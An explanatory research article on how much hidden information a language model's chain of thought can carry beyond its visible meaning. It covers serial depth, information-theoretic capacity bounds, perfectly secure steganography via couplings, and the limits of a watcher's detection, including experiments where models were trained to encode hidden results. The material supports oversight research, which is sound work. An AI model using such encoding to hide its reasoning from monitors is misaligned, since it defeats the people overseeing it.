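# How much hidden information text-only reasoning can carry beyond its visible meaning

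## What does it mean to make a model reason through text?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, one small piece at a time. Many current models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It is mostly in ordinary language, so a person or a second model can read it and look for mistakes or a plan to misbehave. But words that look like plain working could also carry information that only the model can use in later steps. Hiding a message in something that looks ordinary is an old practice called steganography, and a well-developed mathematical theory describes how much information can be hidden this way.

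*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the technique in its modern form. After seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, a large enough model would write intermediate steps of its own. The paper described these steps as an interpretable window on the model's behaviour, but cautioned that nobody could yet fully characterise the computation behind an answer. Developers have since trained models to reason at length in text, using reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that this training mostly doesn't grade the reasoning text itself. The text affects the reward only through the answer it leads to, so the reward alone doesn't train the model to use words in the sense a reader would take them.

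### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, it passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer transforms long lists of numbers called activations, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this as S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)), where S(k) is the text after k new tokens, M is the model and ⊕ means "joined to".

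Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of network in which activations move up through the layers and, at each layer, from earlier tokens to later ones. They never move down, so a result computed near the top can get back to the lower layers only as a written token. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the chain of thought at some point.

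"Serial" is the important word there. Adding up 1,000 numbers is not very serial, because one can add them in pairs simultaneously, then add the 500 results in pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. As far as anyone knows, there is no such shortcut in general for following a computer program in which each instruction depends on the result of the last.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this by breaking a network down into elementary operations on at most two numbers each, then counting the operations on the longest path that does not pass through anything readable, such as a token. For the smallest model examined in Google's Gemma 3 family, with about a billion parameters, the count is at most 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds eight operations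 to this bound. At the model's maximum text length the bound is 4,490, and for the largest model in the family it is 11,662.

These figures count operations rather than "thoughts". *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximation for a standard transformer in which a single layer accounts for 82 of these operations, mostly to sum long lists, if its activations are 4,096 numbers wide and the text is 131,072 tokens long. The paper counts slightly differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and finds no open-source chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly over recent years, and developers have mostly made computations longer by having models write more.

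Complexity theory leads to the same conclusion for very long inputs. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside a class called TC⁰, roughly the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve however long the input grows. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that written steps add little to what a transformer can compute if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but add a good deal if it grows in proportion to the length. With no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any computer program. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) supports the theory with experiments in which transformers could express the solution to three serial problems only by writing out steps. The theorems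 concern what some setting of the weights could compute, not whether training would find that setting.

### What later steps can see besides the text

Because activations move sideways from earlier tokens to later ones, "reasoning through text" is a looser description than it sounds. Suppose a model computes a result in its middle layers while processing the fiftieth token. At the sixtieth token, the upper layers can use that result directly, even though it never appeared in the text. So the model can gain further sequential depth only by writing text, but information can also reach later tokens through activations.

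Levy and colleagues correctly observe that the model could recompute all its stored activations from the tokens, and in that sense only the text persists. This offers an overseer little reassurance, because the model recomputes the activations with its own weights, while the overseer has only the words. It is less clear how much models use stored activations to pass information forward. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little deliberate storing of information for later tokens in small models and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, the features most useful for predicting later tokens were mostly not the ones stored for later use.

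A strict text-only bottleneck prevents earlier activations from carrying information to later reasoning. One instance of the model writes some text, and a fresh instance receives only that text, without the stored activations or the original question. The question has to be withheld because an instance that received both it and the same text would rebuild the same activations.

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained models under this restriction. The model read a question, wrote a chain of thought, and then had to answer from that text alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 19.6% before training to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a similarly trained model that could still see the question. The restricted model did slightly better than the unrestricted one on the science questions of ARC-Challenge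 (79.9% against 78.6%), but fell 13 points behind on the general-knowledge test MMLU. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) describes a related design that clears the context at intervals during the reasoning and restarts the model from a fresh prompt and a short stretch of its latest text.

Even a strict bottleneck, which forces information through the text, does not ensure that the text's visible meaning carries all of it. Viteri and colleagues concede that the model writing the reasoning could in principle hide the answer there by steganography, though they think their training discourages this. As evidence, they report that reasoning written by Llama also helped other models reach the answer, including GPT-2, which is far too weak to decode anything sophisticated. This is good evidence that much of the useful content was in plain language, but it does not rule out additional content that only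 Llama could use.

All of this depends on the architecture. In what is called latent reasoning, some experimental models feed activations from the last layer back into the first in place of a token. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that a model with a depth of 10,000 that took a hundred such steps in a row would have an unread depth of a million. Written summaries, memories and messages between agents don't add to unread depth. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has therefore asked companies to disclose whether their agents communicate or store memories in activations. Sheffield and colleagues also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, those models still need text for long serial work.

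### Measuring what a text carries

The basic measures of information come from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon's 1948 paper that founded information theory. A writer's choice between near-synonyms can illustrate them.

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If a writer is equally likely to open a sentence with "so" or "thus", the choice gives the reader one bit. Eight equally likely openings would give three bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

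Entropy extends this to options that are not equally likely. It is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option. If a writer uses "so" half the time, "thus" a quarter of the time, and "hence" and "therefore" an eighth of the time each, the entropy is 1.75 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits for four equally likely words. If the writer always used "so", the entropy would be zero and the choice of word could carry no message.

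Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a sender writes "so" for 0 and "thus" for 1, with both equally likely, and an editor swaps the word one time in ten. The receiver starts with one bit of uncertainty about what the sender wrote. After reading the word, the receiver still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty on average, because the editor might have swapped it. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the editor swapped the word half the time, the mutual information would be zero, even though the receiver would still guess right half the time by chance.

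Channel capacity is the most mutual information that any way of using the channel can achieve. With the same editor, a sender who writes "so" nine times out of ten conveys 0.21 bits per word. An even split conveys 0.53 bits, the most of any split, so that is the capacity. Shannon's central theorem is that a sender with a good enough code can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired. A thousand such words could therefore reliably carry almost 530 bits.

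Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. For probabilities P and Q it is Σ P log₂(P/Q), which is zero only when they agree. Suppose ordinary writers use "so" three times in four, and someone hiding messages uses it half the time. The divergence of the hider's probabilities from the ordinary ones is 0.21 bits per word. This is how much evidence an observer who knows both sets of probabilities gains, on average, from each word the hider writes. Fifty words give about ten bits, which favors the hypothesis that the writer is hiding messages by roughly a thousand to one.

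Hidden capacity is the number of bits that someone can recover from a text, under stated conditions, beyond what its visible meaning conveys. To separate hidden information from visible information, Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, gave the sender a random string of bits, M, and measured the mutual information between M and the string that a decoder recovered. Because M had no connection to the question, any bits of it that the decoder recovered must have been hidden.

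To estimate the figure with little work, they counted how often the whole string came through intact and treated every other case as completely scrambled. By their formula, a 30-bit string that survives half the time gives about 14 bits per text. This estimate tends to be low, since a string with 29 of 30 bits correct counts as lost. The figure also depends on the stated conditions, because a text that carries many bits to a receiver who has the code can carry none to one who lacks it.

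### Two prisoners, or one

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem, which is still the standard way to frame hidden communication. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will carry messages between them only if he can read them, and he may try to fool them with forgeries. The prisoners need to hide their plans in innocent-looking letters and to tell which letters are genuine. A passive warden only reads the letters. An active warden also rewrites them, for example with a paraphraser, a trusted model that rewords text while keeping its meaning.

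When a model reasons through text, the same model writes the text and reads it. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who stands before a problem on a whiteboard, can add one word at a time, and loses all memory every ten seconds. That person might well write abbreviations or apparent gibberish that only they can understand.

Hiding information is easier for the model than for Simmons's prisoners in that it doesn't have to agree on a code first. It writes and reads the text with the same weights, so any code that training has put into them is available at both ends. But a prisoner knows the escape plan before writing the letter, while a model that needs the text to reason does not yet have its result. This makes hiding harder, because the model must work out each piece, disguise it and later recover it within the limited depth available at each token, while keeping the text innocent-looking.

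### Four behaviours that share a reputation

People use "hidden reasoning" to mean four things, and a small computation helps to distinguish them. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and one can calculate each from those before it. Levy and colleagues use the sequence to illustrate two of the meanings, reasoning left out of the text and encoded reasoning, and the example extends easily to the other two.

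| Behaviour | What a reader sees | Where the work happens | With the Catalan numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning left out of the text | Readable but incomplete working | Partly in the activations | The model works out two numbers at a time and writes only the second |
| Hidden messaging | Innocent text about something else | Before the hiding starts | The model already has 42 and hides it in a letter about gardening |
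| Encoded reasoning | Working that others cannot read correctly | In the text, step by step | The model writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, having added ten to each |
| Steganographic reasoning | Innocent text about something else | In the text, step by step | The model hides each number in the gardening letter and reads the earlier ones back to get the next |

Steganographic reasoning is encoded reasoning in text that also passes for something harmless. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes it from hidden messaging. The distinction matters because, as the title suggests, a model may be able to do one but not the other. In steganographic reasoning, the model uses the values it has hidden in the text to compute the next one. A model that could have computed every value without the text has only sent itself a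 hidden message.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Roger and Greenblatt's "encoded reasoning" is closer to steganographic reasoning as defined here, and other researchers have applied "steganographic" to reasoning that is merely illegible. A result reported under either name therefore needs to be checked against what the model did.

### Arguing from what is not there

These distinctions matter because of how an overseer might use a chain of thought. Catching a model that writes down a plan to cheat is useful and requires no theory. A more ambitious use is to infer that a model is safe because its chain of thought contains no such plan. Suppose tests show that a coding agent cannot plan an elaborate sabotage without writing out its steps. The overseer reads everything the agent wrote, finds no such planning, and concludes that none took place. Schulz and colleagues describe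 the general argument that if some reasoning is absent from the chain of thought, the model is not using an ability that requires that reasoning.

The inference first requires that the dangerous act take long serial reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the most severe risks but call it an open question, and they expect fewer tasks to require it as models do more in their activations. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore asks for evidence that a model could not cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

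The overseer must also be able to recognise any planning in the text, and the four behaviours affect this differently. Ordinary encoded reasoning does limited damage to the argument so long as it looks strange, since an overseer who sees gibberish can refuse to clear the model. Hidden messaging inside one model passes along only what the model had already worked out by other means. Hidden messaging between instances is more worrying, because it could carry a plan from an unmonitored place to a monitored one. Steganographic reasoning defeats the inference, because the long computation does go through the text, as the architecture requires, but an overseer who reads every word sees only something harmless, such as a letter about gardening.

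Depth calculations cannot show whether a model's reasoning will be readable. Sheffield and colleagues classify a chain of thought as readable based on how developers built and trained the model, even if its text later becomes garbled, so that the measure is available before training starts. The main reason to expect readable reasoning is that models learn to write from human text and, by default, seem to use words much as people do. Korbak and colleagues base their case on this, but warn that heavier reinforcement learning could gradually change how models use words.

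The overseer may not need to exclude every hidden bit, however. A single bit is enough to pass on a decision already taken, such as whether to act today, but a long plan needs many intermediate results that must survive until the model uses them. Roger and Greenblatt's proposed defence relies on this difference, because if rewriting leaves few enough hidden bits in each stretch of text, and the overseer rewrites often enough, the model cannot carry a long computation from one stretch to the next.

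## How much could a text carry if nothing were done to stop it?

Roger and Greenblatt's defence works only if rewriting leaves few enough hidden bits, so it helps to know how many a text could carry before rewriting. Counting the different texts a model could write gives an upper limit on that number, whatever code the model might use.

### Counting every possible text

If a model has a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 130,000 bits, or about 17. A thousand tokens could therefore carry about 17,000 bits, roughly two kilobytes. No code can carry more, because each message needs a different text and the number of texts of a given length is limited.

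To reach this ceiling, a model would have to use every token equally often, which would produce gibberish that any reader would reject. In *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) calculate how much a sender can hide when a warden tests each text and rejects those that fail. If neither the warden nor transmission errors change the text, the sender's total capacity in bits is essentially log₂ of the number of texts that pass the test. They assume that the sender knows the test, which makes this a worst case for the warden.

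A filter can reject most texts and still barely reduce the capacity. In one of their examples, the texts are strings of zeros and ones, and the filter rejects any string with more ones than zeros, which is about half of all long strings. But halving the number of permitted strings removes only one bit in total, however long the string is, so the capacity stays at one bit per symbol. Similarly, a filter that rejected 999 texts in every thousand would remove about ten bits. To cut the capacity of a thousand tokens from 17,000 bits to 2,500, a filter would have to reject all but one in 2¹⁴⁵⁰⁰ of the possible texts. Requiring normal-looking writing does reject texts on that scale, since almost no random sequence of tokens looks like normal writing.

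### Counting the texts a model would actually write

Text that has to pass as a model's ordinary output can carry no more hidden information than the entropy of that output. The entropy of a whole text is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Roger and Greenblatt measured this for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from 2023. They generated one answer to each question in two datasets, added up the entropies of the model's next-token probabilities over each answer, and averaged the totals.

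| Questions | Entropy per answer | Length of answer | Entropy per 1,000 bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 783 ± 34 bits | 1,274 bytes | 615 bits |
| Mathematics problems (AQUA-RAT) | 521 ± 25 bits | 807 bytes | 646 bits |

Their table labels the lengths "chars", but its caption gives the unit as bytes. The difference is small for plain English, because an ordinary letter takes one byte.

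A kilobyte of this model's answers therefore has 600 to 650 bits of entropy, about as much as 80 bytes of random data. If a token averages four bytes, that is roughly 2.5 bits per token, far below the maximum of 17 that the vocabulary allows. English written by people is a little less predictable to a model of this size. *LLMZip* (2023) reports that a compressor built on LLaMA-7B uses 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character to encode such text.

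Entropy also depends heavily on the model's training. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that was not trained as an assistant, has about 5.9 bits of entropy per token when it continues snippets of web text. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) expresses entropy as a branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model chooses between. Training a raw text predictor to be an assistant typically divides this number by two to five, which removes between 1 and 2.3 bits per token. At the start of an answer, this training can reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2, which lowers entropy from 3.6 bits to 0.3.

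Most of the entropy in a long chain of thought comes from a minority of tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, as it worked on competition mathematics. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means that one option had nearly all the probability. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports the same pattern, with the lowest-entropy 60% of tokens contributing almost nothing to the total.

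Wang and colleagues don't report the average entropy over all tokens or the base of their logarithms. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, their figures imply an average of at least 0.19 bits per token. The least uncertain four fifths of tokens can contribute at most 0.3 bits to that average, so its true value depends on how uncertain the remaining fifth are. Even at the minimum, entropy adds up with length, so a 10,000-token chain of thought would have more than 1,900 bits.

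Reinforcement learning seems to leave most of these choices where they were. After Wang and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model to get correct answers, about 87% of the highest-entropy positions were the same as in the original model.

### What is said and how it is worded

The tokens with the most entropy in Qwen's reasoning were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", at points where the reasoning could go in different directions. Those with the least were word endings and fragments of code or formulas. A choice between "so" and "thus" changes only the wording, but a choice between "suppose" and "however" can change everything that follows. Both add to the entropy, and the chain rule of information theory separates them:

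H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning)

The last term is the entropy that remains in the wording once the meaning is fixed. The equation is exact if each text has only one meaning.

Suppose someone asks a model for an example of a prime number. The model picks 7, 11, 13 or 17 with equal probability, then states its choice in one of two equally likely ways. There are eight possible sentences and three bits of entropy, two in the meaning and one in the wording. The model could use all three bits to send a hidden message. A reader can see that it chose 13 over 7, but has no reason to think that the choice stands for anything. The two bits in the meaning are the semantic channel. An overseer who put every answer into standard wording would remove the bit in the wording but leave these two.

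It is hard to say how the hundreds of bits in a real answer divide between meaning and wording, because that depends on which differences in wording count as differences in meaning. Compression research gives a hint. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports that the best methods for reproducing a text exactly compress it to about a tenth of its original size. The paper's own method, which lets the receiver ask questions and doesn't require a word-for-word copy, can convey some responses in fewer than ten bits.

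This suggests that most of an answer's entropy has little to do with how useful the answer is. But ten bits would be a poor estimate of the entropy of meaning, because such a protocol succeeds only when the receiver can supply most of the content itself. It may also discard the choice of example along with the choice of words, and a sender could use either choice to hide a message.

### Hiding a message without changing the odds

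A sender can reach the entropy ceiling without being detected, because hiding messages can leave the probability of every text unchanged. The cryptographer Christian Cachin called a scheme perfectly secure if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of ordinary texts and texts with hidden messages is zero, which means that no statistical test can tell the two apart.

Suppose a model, at some point in its text, would write "so" half the time, and "thus" and "hence" a quarter of the time each. The entropy of this choice is 1.5 bits. The hidden message is a string of random-looking bits, so its next two bits are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. The table gives the probability of each combination of message and word under one possible scheme.

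| Next two hidden bits | "so" | "thus" | "hence" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

A watcher sees only the words, which appear at their usual frequencies. A receiver who sees "thus" or "hence" learns both bits. A receiver who sees "so" learns only that the first bit is 0, and the next word can carry the second bit. On average the word carries 1.5 bits, which is all of its entropy.

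A table like this, of joint probabilities with fixed row and column totals, is called a coupling. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) proves that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling between the scrambled message and ordinary text. This is because any scheme has a table of how often each message goes with each text. The column totals are how often a watcher sees each text, and perfect security means that these frequencies match those of ordinary text.

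Some couplings are useless to a sender. Someone who ignored the message and picked words at random would also produce the right totals, but would convey nothing. The information conveyed is

I(message; text) = H(message) + H(text) − H(message, text)

and the totals fix the first two terms. The sender therefore conveys the most when the joint entropy, the last term, is as small as possible, and the table that achieves this is a minimum entropy coupling. In the example above the sum is 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5 bits. For the sender who ignores the message it is 2 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 0.

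Real probabilities are rarely as simple as halves and quarters. *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) describes finding a minimum-entropy coupling in general as strongly NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Fast approximations exist, and Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, put the best guarantee at about 0.53 bits above the minimum. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) argues that a sender who uses such approximations keeps losing capacity as the text goes on. Losing half a bit per token would be serious in text that has only 2.5 bits per token.

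Sokota and colleagues recover some of the wasted capacity. If "thus" and "hence" both stood for the same hidden bit, the choice between them would carry no hidden information, so their method uses that choice to encode later parts of the message.

With newer software, a sender can hide nearly as many bits as the text's entropy allows. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, compared several methods by hiding random 128-bit messages in GPT-2's output. The method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conveyed 4.16 bits per token, or 71% of the entropy. Yan and Murawaki's own method conveyed 5.93 bits per token, or 99.98%, without changing the model's probabilities. At that rate, a 128-bit message needs about 22 tokens. Three people who tried to pick out the texts with hidden messages were right 47.8% of the time, about what guessing would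 achieve.

### The conditions behind the theorem

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume that the sender and receiver share a secret key, that both know the probabilities of ordinary text, and that the sender has the source of randomness the scheme requires. They also assume that the text arrives unaltered.

The key scrambles the message so that its bits look random. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2011) shows that a sender doesn't need a key if the message already looks random. A watcher who knew the method could then extract the bits, but couldn't tell whether they were a message or noise.

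Their scheme doesn't require anyone to know the probabilities either, as long as each symbol depends only on a limited number of earlier ones. Certain rearrangements of a passage are then equally likely whatever the probabilities are, and the sender encodes the message by choosing one of them. As passages get longer, the rate approaches the full entropy. Wang and Moulin also prove, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, that a positive rate is possible when the symbols are independent, whereas the few earlier perfectly secure schemes had rates that shrank towards zero.

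Ryabko and Ryabko also prove that this cannot work for every source. For some sources with almost the maximum entropy, any perfectly secure scheme with a steady rate must be exponentially complex, because in effect it has to contain a description of a large share of the texts the source could produce. They think human writing is probably such a source. Hiding information in a language model's output is easier, because the model is itself a compact description of the probabilities.

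The entropy of ordinary text is also a firm limit only if the warden knows what ordinary text looks like. Harmsen and Pearlman's result implies that the sender can use the highest-entropy pattern of writing that passes the warden's test. If the warden would not notice someone using "so", "thus" and "hence" equally often, the choice of word could carry log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, instead of 1.5. The limit moves closer to 17 bits per token as the warden's test gets weaker.

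### When a model writes to itself

A model that reasons in text already meets some of these conditions. Its weights can serve as a shared key, and it reads its own text back unaltered unless someone rewrites it. But the model does not control the random choices, because a separate program, the sampler, draws each token.

To store a result in the choice between "so" and "thus", the model has to raise the probability of one of them close to 100%. At 90%, the sampler picks the wrong word one time in ten, like the editor who swaps one word in ten, and the word conveys at most 0.53 bits. The more random a choice is, the less of a hidden result it can store. The 783 bits that Roger and Greenblatt measured were randomness from the sampler, with the question held fixed. If Llama had stored results in some of those choices, the choices would have been more predictable and the measured entropy lower.

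There is a more basic difference between a model and an ordinary sender, which is that the model has no news to send. Its activations are a fixed function of the prompt and the tokens so far. If Z is a result that it has computed, then

H(Z | prompt, earlier tokens) = 0

A later stage that still has the prompt and those tokens could in principle work out Z again, so a token that encodes Z gives it no new information in Shannon's sense. But the token can save computation. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so a reader who is told that they are 83 and 97 gains no Shannon information but doesn't have to search for them. Measures of usable information try to capture this kind of benefit.

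Roger and Greenblatt built an example of this with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each question came with a short biography giving the user's year of birth and whether they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To give the answer that matched the user's politics, the model first had to work out the election year. The researchers trained it to open its answer with one of 18 bland introductions, each standing for a different year. The biography remained in the context and already determined the year, so the introduction added no Shannon information. Yet the model matched the user's beliefs 80% of the time, up from 54% when it answered directly. Introductions chosen at random didn't help, so the benefit came from the encoded year, not the extra words.

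Under a strict text-only bottleneck, the fresh instance never sees the question, so anything the text conveys about the question is new information in Shannon's sense.

The ceilings apply whether the result came from outside or from the model's own computation, because they come from counting texts. If two results lead to the same text, a later stage cannot use the text to tell them apart. Passing on one of K equally likely results therefore takes log₂ K bits. Eighteen election years, for example, need 18 distinguishable introductions, or 4.2 bits, and with only four introductions some years would have had to share one. If the text must also match ordinary probabilities, an answer with 783 bits of entropy has room for at most 24 numbers of 32 bits each.

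This is why Roger and Greenblatt could test the channel with random messages from outside. They note that the test may overestimate what a model could do, since their encoding programs could take many serial steps and use elaborate codes set up in advance. It may also underestimate what a future model could do if it discovers codes people would not think of.

Text can carry hidden information even when the sampler always picks the most likely token. The entropy for any one question falls to zero, but different questions can lead to different results and so to different wordings. Roger and Greenblatt ran most of their prompted schemes at this setting, with the hidden message in the prompt, and each answer still carried several bits before rewriting.

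Capacity limits how much a model can carry forward at one time, but a long computation doesn't always need to carry much. For example, a model might have to track the order of five cups as someone swaps them around. There are 120 possible orders, so recording the current one takes just under seven bits. If the model updates its record after each swap, it never has to carry more than that, even over a thousand swaps. On the Llama figures, about eleven bytes of ordinary text, or roughly two words, have enough entropy to hold that record.

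## Can a watcher tell that a text is carrying something hidden?

A model may be able to hide a seven-bit record in two words, but doing so could still leave traces. If it wrote "thus" more often than it otherwise would, someone who read enough of its text might notice. A passive warden, who can read the text but not change it, must decide from such traces whether the text is ordinary or contains hidden information. This is a hypothesis test, and statistical theory can be used to calculate a limit on how well any warden can do.

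### False alarms and misses

A warden can flag an ordinary text, which is a false alarm, or clear a text with a hidden message, which is a miss. The warden could avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, or all misses by flagging everything. The Neyman-Pearson theorem gives the test with the fewest misses for a given rate of false alarms. In this test, the warden divides the probability of the text if it held a message by its probability if it were ordinary, and flags the text when the ratio passes a threshold.

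Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, based a definition of security on this test. Let P_C be the probabilities of ordinary texts, or cover texts, and P_S the probabilities of texts with hidden messages. A scheme is ε-secure if

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C log₂(P_C/P_S) ≤ ε

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence, in bits, that an ordinary text gives that it is ordinary. Its value depends a little on the order of the two distributions. In the earlier example of "so", each word from the hider gave on average 0.21 bits of evidence of hiding, while each word from an ordinary writer gave 0.19 bits of evidence that nothing was hidden.

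Cachin derives a limit on wardens who never raise a false alarm, a rule that outsiders might impose to protect the innocent. Suppose such a warden misses hidden messages with probability β. The warden then clears ordinary texts with probability 1 and texts with hidden messages with probability β, so the divergence between the two sets of verdicts is

1 × log₂(1/β) + 0 = log₂(1/β)

The warden works out the verdict from the text, and processing a text can discard evidence but never add any. The divergence between verdicts therefore cannot exceed the divergence between texts. This gives log₂(1/β) ≤ D, or

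β ≥ 2^(−D)

Suppose a code adds 0.001 bits of divergence with each token. After 1,000 tokens, the total divergence D is 1 bit, so the warden must miss at least half of the texts with hidden messages. After 10,000 tokens, D is 10 bits, and that minimum falls to 1 in 1,024.

| Tokens | Total divergence | Lowest possible miss rate with no false alarms | Approximate miss rate of the best test with 1% false alarms |
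| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 bits | 93% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 50% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 10 bits | 0.1% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 100 bits | practically zero | practically zero |

The bound overstates what a warden could detect. A language model gives almost every text some probability, however small, so a warden who never raised a false alarm could flag almost nothing. The last column is more realistic. It assumes that the evidence comes in many small, independent pieces and that the warden accepts one false alarm in a hundred. Under those assumptions, even the best possible test would miss about one text in twelve at 10,000 tokens.

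The warden can detect a hidden code more reliably in longer texts. By Stein's lemma, if the warden accepts any fixed rate of false alarms, the best test's miss rate eventually shrinks exponentially with length, at a rate set by the divergence per token. Cachin also offers a definition of security for long texts that divides the divergence by the length. By that measure, a code with a divergence of 0.001 bits per token is equally secure at every length, even though a warden who reads enough text will catch it.

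A sender who wants to stay close to undetectable can depart very little from the statistics of ordinary text. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, use a bound on the sum of the warden's false-alarm and miss rates, which is 1 if the warden guesses blindly. The sum is at least 1 − √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy between ordinary text and text with a hidden message, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). To be sure of keeping the sum above 0.9, the sender must keep D below 0.02 nats, or 0.029 bits. If each token adds 0.001 bits to D, that allows about 29 tokens.

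### The square root law

Since a watcher will eventually detect information hidden at a constant rate, a careful sender has to hide less per token as the text gets longer. To see how much less, suppose a text has many places where either "so" or "thus" would fit, and ordinary writers choose "so" three-quarters of the time. The sender uses some of these places to store random-looking bits, so each word appears there half the time.

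In 1,200 such places, ordinary writing contains about 900 uses of "so", give or take 15. Hiding 60 bits lowers the expected count by 15, which could easily be chance. In 4,800 places the chance variation only doubles, to 30, because it grows with the square root of the number of places. The hider can therefore store 120 bits at the same risk, which is twice the payload in four times the text. El-Arsh and colleagues use the same example to explain the law. If the hider kept storing 60 bits per 1,200 places, the count of "so" after 120,000 places would be 1,500 too low, ten times the chance variation.

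The same result follows from the divergence. If a sender hides m bits in n tokens, the share of tokens disturbed is proportional to m/n. For small disturbances the divergence per token grows with the square of that share, so over the whole text

D ≈ c × n × (m/n)² = c × m²/n

where c depends on the code and the cover. To keep D constant, m has to grow in proportion to √n. If 10 bits are safe in 1,000 tokens, then 100 bits are safe in 100,000, and the safe rate has dropped from one bit per hundred tokens to one per thousand.

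Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, proves a simple version of the square root law for covers made of independent random bits. If the payload grows faster than the square root of the cover's length, an arbitrarily accurate detector exists for long enough covers, but if it grows more slowly, every detector becomes arbitrarily bad. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) extends the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before, provided that the sender's changes are independent of each other. Ker also reports that the law matched the performance of actual detectors.

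The law limits how many places a sender can change, but the choice of places can also carry information, so the law slightly understates how many bits can be hidden. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) reports that about √n changes can hide a message whose length grows as √n × log n. With the log n factor, a sender who could hide 10 bits in 1,000 tokens could hide about 167 in 100,000.

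Detection depends on the total length of text the warden can examine together. Suppose a model's answers are 200 tokens long and each token adds 0.001 bits of divergence from normal text. No test could reliably flag a single answer. But 5,000 answers have a total divergence of 1,000 bits, which is enough to establish that the model is hiding something, even if the warden can't tell where. Ker calls this pooling and lists finding good ways to combine the evidence as an open problem.

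### When the payload keeps pace with the text

The law applies to a sender who alters a cover without fully understanding it. A sender who knows the exact probabilities of ordinary text can match them, as the coupling schemes for language models do, so D stays at zero and the payload grows in proportion to length. Ker describes how a sender with unlimited ordinary covers can also do this, by drawing covers until one happens to match the message.

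Sobers and colleagues cite a proof that a sender with write access to the cover can also escape the square root law by carefully choosing which parts to overwrite, even if the warden knows the probabilities of ordinary covers. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, advise taking the law "with a pinch of salt". They think square-root and proportional models of capacity growth differ mainly in their assumptions about which steganographic methods are realistic.

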